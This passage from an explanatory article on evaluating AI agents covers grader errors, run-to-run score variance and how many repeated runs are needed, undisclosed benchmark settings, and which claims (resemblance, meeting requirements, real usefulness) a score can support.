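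Evaluators also have to repeat the controls whenever the grading software changes. Liu describes a check that misread four files and reduced their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. Even a correct, publicly announced repair reordered one leaderboard. Liu therefore recommends that benchmark maintainers report the fraction of runs they graded, use a fixed version of the grading software, and publish score changes when they update it.

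### How much changes from run to run

The control submissions test the scorer, but an agent's own behavior also varies. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agent has to decide whether to use a published specialist model and, if so, get it working. Three of the tasks are scored on a scale where 0 is what the agent's own language model achieves alone and 1 is what the specialist model achieves.

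The researchers varied how much information the agent received, how it reasoned, how strongly it was prompted to check its work, how much time it had and which language model it used. This gave 432 configurations per task, and they recorded 18,240 runs. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, and the remaining 46% was explained by changes in configuration.

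With one run per configuration, then, more than half of the variation is noise. Averaging *n* runs divides the noise by *n*. If we apply the same proportions, the share of variance that reflects real differences between configurations becomes

0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54/*n*)

With three runs, this is 72%, and with five it is 81%. Getting to 90% takes 11 runs.

The 54% figure is specific to this experiment, which used Qwen3.5 models with at most 20 minutes per task. It would have been smaller if the configurations had differed more. Dropping runs that made no genuine attempt also removed some of the most extreme variation. The number of runs should therefore be based on the noise measured on each benchmark.

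*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that, in a coding competition with 58 tasks on its public leaderboard, the same agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. The difference between two agents' scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 tasks. If each agent is run only once, their scores need to differ by more than four tasks before the gap is clearly larger than the noise.

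That calculation applies only to those 58 tasks. A different set of 58 would contain a different mix of easy and hard tasks. If an agent can solve about half of all such tasks, its score on a random set of 58 has a standard deviation of 3.8 tasks. Repeated runs on the same tasks can't remove the part of this variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

Published scores can also differ because of undisclosed settings. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines what well-known papers reveal about how they ran their evaluations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the audit because papers reported different results for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers couldn't tell whether the cause was the agent's set-up, the sampling settings, the choice of tasks or the version of the grader.

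### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even a score that passes every check supports only certain claims. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) advises benchmark creators to define what they want to measure, measure only that, and justify the connection between the two. Creators often don't state the limits of their benchmarks. Eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

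For tasks with no single correct answer, people commonly make three claims about an agent:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Its work resembles the experts' | Similarity to one or more references, with independent experts' scores for comparison | Whether the work functions, and whether different work would be just as good |
| Its work meets the requirements | Direct tests or a validated rubric, with control submissions that get the right scores | Whether the list of requirements is complete, and whether using the agent saves anything |
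| It is useful at work | A comparison of people's results with and without the agent, including time spent on checking and repair | Whether the benefit carries over to other people and jobs |

Whether an agent's work resembles the reference, meets the requirements and is useful are separate questions, and evidence on one often doesn't settle the next. A simulator file can closely resemble the reference and still fail to run, so an evaluator with only a similarity score shouldn't write that the agent "solved" the task. A file that meets every requirement isn't useful if an engineer needs as long to check it as to write it. The earlier file that lacked only a bracket shows that work can also be useful despite failing a requirement.

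Lu and colleagues draw this distinction in their list of limitations. Their questions test whether a model can reason about filmed actions and hypothetical problems, but no robot carried out the plans. A score of 45 is therefore evidence about the model's answers, and better answers may or may not make a robot more reliable.

Testing the third claim requires an experiment that most benchmarks don't attempt. An evaluator could give engineers a set of real tasks, randomly assign each task to be done with or without the agent, and measure the time until an independent reviewer accepts the result. The evaluator would also need to monitor the accepted work for some time, because a faulty database set-up can pass review and fail weeks later.
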